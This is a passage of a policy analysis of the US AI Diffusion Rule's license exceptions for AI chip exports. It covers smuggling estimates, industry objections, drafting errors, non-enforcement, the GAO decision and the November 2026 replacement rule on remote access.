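Researchers have found evidence of smuggling in both small and large orders. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled two main routes. In one, shell companies bought relatively small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies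 as fronts and bought in bulk from server makers or chip companies.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gave a higher total based on later evidence. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, many of them untested in court. Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list, and both were far too big for LPP. But one case involved 1,776 H100s, just above the annual limit, and another about 1,600 chips. Press reports that Epoch AI reviewed also described sellers in China with dozens of chips each, and one who said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

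There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that small orders were a minor problem. Large schemes may be easier for investigators and journalists to find, and some chips sold in small lots in China could have arrived in large ones. More importantly, smugglers made these purchases when a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could order any number of H100s without a license. If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule, large orders would have needed a license or validated status, giving smugglers more reason to keep their orders small. Moving 140,000 H100s a year through LPP would have taken at least 83 front companies, each buying up to the limit. Running that many would be hard but possible for an organized network.

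### The case for keeping the exception

BIS would at least have received the names of these companies. The earlier controls had required neither a license nor a notice for most middle-group countries, so even an imperfect certification was an improvement. Patel and colleagues conceded that smugglers using LPP would leave more of a paper trail. In June 2025, CNAS recommended that BIS require notification of exports, reexports and changes of ownership. LPP would have provided part of this, but by then BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

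The records would have been much more useful if BIS had required the certification to state quantities. Export declarations would have shown quantities only for shipments from the United States, and BIS could not count on a buyer that gave a false name for its parent company to report honestly when it reached the limit. If the template had included the quantity, delivery address and operator, legitimate buyers would have spent a few more minutes filling it in, and BIS could have more easily spotted unrelated companies sending their chips to one building.

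Lowering the limit would have made buying chips harder for some LPP buyers, because any buyer above it would have needed a license and its chips would have counted against the country allocation. Universities and hospitals were the White House's main examples of LPP buyers, but a cut to 500 H100s would probably not have affected many of them, since it would still have allowed about $12 million of chips a year at Anthropic's price. Larger research centers and small cloud companies that wanted between 500 and 1,699 H100s a year had the most to lose.

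## The complaint of complexity, and the end of the rule

Anthropic wanted BIS to make LPP stricter, but several companies that sell AI chips and build data centers thought the rule was already too demanding. On January 13, 2025, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages. A week earlier, Oracle executive Ken Glueck had attacked a draft in a blog post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He expected American chip companies to lose much of their foreign market to Chinese ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the government had rushed the rule out without meaningful input from industry. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the aim of keeping AI chips in secure data centers but opposed the quantity limits for the middle group.

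Most of these objections concern the worldwide license requirement and the country allocations, so clearer exceptions would not have answered them. Microsoft could not have used AIA for a data center in Warsaw, no matter how well BIS had drafted the exception. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, Gayed (2026) objects from a free-market standpoint, calling the allocations an unworkable system of rationing. Clearer exceptions would not have answered that objection either.

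A narrower complaint is that the exceptions were too hard to use. How fair that is depends on what exporters had to do before the rule. Selling to a German company had needed no license, so AIA's certificate and notices were extra work. But selling even one H100 to a hospital in Kazakhstan had required a license, and LPP's paperwork would have been less of a burden than applying for one.

### The defense, and the paperwork estimates

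The Bureau of Industry and Security described its changes for allied countries as minimal, because companies there could generally still buy without a license once they had signed a certification. It expected small orders elsewhere to continue without interruption as long as it was notified. It also gave companies four months to learn the rule before they had to comply.

BIS could have added that exporters were already checking who owned their customers. Since October 2023 they had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a parent in an arms-embargoed destination, wherever the company was. If the parent was elsewhere, exporters now also had to find out whether it was in an allied or middle-group country. This added real work, but much less than if they had not already been checking ownership.

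Outside supporters of chip controls, such as Anthropic and CNAS, asked for tighter limits and more reporting, not for simpler exceptions.

The industry association had a stronger case on process. BIS used an exemption in export control law that let it issue the rule without first proposing it for public comment. It prepared no analysis of the rule's effect on small businesses, because the law did not require one. Companies could comment after publication, but the comment period ended on May 15, 2025, the same day they had to start complying.

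BIS's paperwork estimates are also hard to accept. It put the average time at 1.5 hours for a filing under a license exception and 29.6 minutes for a license application. For the 800 additional submissions it expected, that gives:

- if all were exception filings: 800 × 1.5 = 1,200 hours
- if all were license applications: 800 × 29.6 minutes ≈ 395 hours

Either total is trivial for an industry in which a single order can cost tens of millions of dollars. But 800 submissions looks too low. That averages fewer than seven for each of the about 120 middle-group countries, yet the White House expected most chip orders to qualify for LPP, and every LPP shipment involved at least one email to BIS.

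An exception filing takes three times as long to prepare as a license application, according to BIS's averages. The comparison excludes the wait for a licensing decision, and avoiding that wait is the main benefit of an exception.

### Mistakes in the text

The exceptions also contained drafting errors. One of the most serious was in section 740.2 of the EAR, a separate section that restricts the use of all license exceptions. For most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam, it lists the only exceptions that exporters may use for advanced chips. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS added ACM to this list, as well as AIA for certain transfers of model weights, but left out LPP.

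Read literally, the text published on January 15 therefore made LPP unavailable in many of the countries where buyers had already needed a license before 2025. BIS probably didn't intend this, because in the preamble it described LPP as available everywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations. But an exporter who relied on that description to ship 100 H100s to Hanoi would have taken a risk.

License Exception AIA (§ 740.27) was inconsistent about when an exporter had to file the buyer's certification. Paragraph (a) required the exporter to obtain the certification "and submit it to BIS" before shipping. Paragraph (c) required submission only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253,000,000 TPP. An exporter sending 100 H100s (1,583,200 TPP) to a German university therefore had to file under paragraph (a) but not under paragraph (c). The preamble favors the paragraph (c) reading, since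 BIS wrote there that exporters would submit certifications "for certain large orders", but a cautious exporter would still have emailed the certification to BIS.

The threshold itself is also unclear. BIS did not say over what period exporters should add up the total, or whether to include chips from other sellers. Suppose a German company buys 10,000 H100s in March and another 10,000 in September from the same exporter:

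- March: 158,320,000 TPP, below the threshold
- September: 316,640,000 TPP in total, above it

The exporter had to file before the "initial" export, but that export was in March, when the exporter had nothing to file. Filing before the September shipment would have been sensible.

Paragraph (c) also excused exporters from providing further certifications if they gave the buyer the notice described in paragraph (b)(4), which does not exist. BIS evidently meant (b)(3), which describes the notice that goes with each shipment. This mistake was harmless because only one notice fits the description.

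BIS considered model weights the easiest items to steal, and it wrote in the preamble that exporters could not use AIA to send them to a company whose ultimate parent was outside the allied countries. But § 740.27 authorized transfers to companies with either their headquarters or their ultimate parent in an allied country. A company headquartered in Berlin with a Polish parent would have qualified under the regulation but not under the preamble. The regulation is the binding text, so BIS had apparently allowed transfers it meant to forbid.

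In § 740.29, which set out License Exception LPP, BIS applied the annual limit to the ultimate parent, but in the preamble it defined the ultimate consignee as the entity that owns the chips. Under the preamble's definition, three subsidiaries of one corporation could each have received 1,699 H100s a year, or 5,097 in all. The regulation prevails here too, so they would have shared one limit. But the regulation's definition fits badly with the rest of § 740.29. Exporters had to ship "directly" to the ultimate consignee, so chips ordered by a Polish subsidiary would have had to go to its parent's head office, possibly on another continent. The head office would also have had to sign the certification.

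In its certification for LPP, a buyer had to count certain products with encryption functions (ECCN 5A002.z) toward its annual limit, but BIS left these products off the list of items eligible for LPP. Buyers would therefore have had to certify how many they had received under an exception that did not cover them. The omission mattered more to sellers of these products, who would have needed a license to send even one to, for example, a Polish hospital. In another paragraph, BIS mistakenly called the exception "License Exception TPP".

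When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended AIA on January 16 to add the condition on chip designers, it also removed two duplicate entries from AIA's list of eligible items. The contradiction over filing and the reference to (b)(4) were still in the eCFR in August 2026.

These mistakes only partly support the narrower complaint. BIS could have corrected them in a short notice, and exporters could have worked around several by sending an extra email or getting a signature from the parent company. But the omission of LPP from § 740.2 left careful exporters with no safe option except to apply for the license that LPP was supposed to replace.

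### Non-enforcement

In early May 2025, a Commerce Department spokesperson called the rule "overly complex" and "overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, the department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

The announcement left the rule's legal status unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later compared the announcement's two published versions. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in the PDF. "Initiated" was more accurate, since Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department had completed a new rulemaking.

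For most sales, this made little practical difference. An exporter shipping H100s to Poland could ignore the new license requirement and needed no exception. The difficulty was with countries where the older license requirements still applied. If an exporter wanted to send chips to a private server factory in Vietnam, ACM was in the regulations and allowed it. But a promise not to punish people for breaking a rule leaves unclear whether they can still rely on the permissions in it. Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear during this period which parts of the rule remained valid.

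### The GAO decision

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

Commerce made two main arguments in its reply of January 30, 2026. The first was that the announcement only started a rulemaking, and that a court would not treat it as a final action. The second was that the department had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

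GAO rejected both arguments on May 12, 2026. It said the courts' test for finality determines when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress can review the agency's actions. It also found that the order to enforcement staff was not preliminary, because it applied to every exporter and did not depend on any further step.

On discretion, GAO distinguished this case from earlier ones in which an agency changed its enforcement priorities but left people's legal obligations in place. In one, the Department of Education temporarily stopped penalizing student borrowers who missed payments, but they still owed the money and interest continued to build up. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as though the Diffusion Rule no longer existed. GAO also cited Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which is hard to reconcile with the idea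 that it was an internal matter.

GAO therefore concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress. It did not reach the same conclusion about the rescission, because Commerce had not yet rescinded the rule. The decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the rule.

A replacement was slow to arrive. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft from White House review.

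### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers in other countries. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule.

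BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and, with it, most of the need for exceptions. Gayed reports that BIS deleted AIA, LPP, the list of allied countries and the system of validated end users for data centers. It also deleted ECCN 4E091, which ended the controls on model weights and the only exception to them.

According to Morrison Foerster, ACM and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remain in force. BIS's summary statement that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing" the Diffusion Rule is therefore a little too broad.

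The effect on ACA is less certain. ACA dates from 2024, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule would not by itself remove it, but could narrow its scope from "any destination worldwide" back to groups D:1 and D:4. This makes no difference for a gaming card going to Poland, because the card no longer needs a license there. It could matter for the same card going to Brazil, and an exporter would have to check the current text of § 740.8.

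BIS introduced a new license requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also restored the older requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Companies in the five new countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments. According to Gayed, monthly reporting starts on December 1, 2026.

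The table compares some orders under the two rules, on the assumption that no company involved has a parent in an arms-embargoed destination and that no data center sells Chinese companies enough computing power to fall under the new restrictions.

| Order | Under the Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H100s for a German-owned company in Germany | AIA | No license required |
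| 3,000 H100s for a Polish cloud company in Poland | License, counted against Poland's allocation | No license required |
| 8,000 H100s for a private server factory in Mexico | ACM | No license required |
| 8,000 H100s for a Malaysian-owned private server factory in Malaysia | ACM | ACM |
| 3,000 H100s for an American company's data center in Brazil | Universal validated status or a license | No license required, but the exporter reports |
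| 3,000 H100s for a Japanese company's data center in Singapore | Universal validated status or a license | License |
| 100 H100s for a Brazilian university | LPP | License |

Exports to most of the world no longer require a license, so those that would have relied on AIA or LPP now need no exception, whatever the quantity. The exemption for American companies, like AIA, depends on ownership, but it leaves out companies from the other 18 allied countries. A Japanese company expanding in Singapore therefore has to apply for a license where an American competitor does not.

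The simpler system is stricter for some buyers, including the Brazilian university. Under the rule it abolished, BIS had considered 1,699 H100s a year too few to worry about, but the university now needs a license for even one. The stricter treatment fits BIS's concern about diversion, since front companies in these countries could also have used LPP.

ACM's survival makes the most sense in places like Malaysia, where a server factory would otherwise need a license even for chips it was going to send on to Germany.

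### Renting out chips

The new rule also deals with a problem that BIS had addressed through AIA's certification. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. In 2025, BIS worked around this by requiring AIA buyers to make a promise about renting.

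BIS now requires a license for the chips themselves if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from arms-embargoed destinations. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

This covers fewer customers than AIA's promise did, because a German provider can now rent any number of chips to a Brazilian company. But it covers more uses, since running a chatbot for a Chinese company can now count, not only training a model. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

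Some of the old complexity has therefore moved from chip sellers to data center operators, who must find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each group of customers uses. BIS adds together facilities that share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two linked sites. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and this counting method as key issues for companies to raise with BIS before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.
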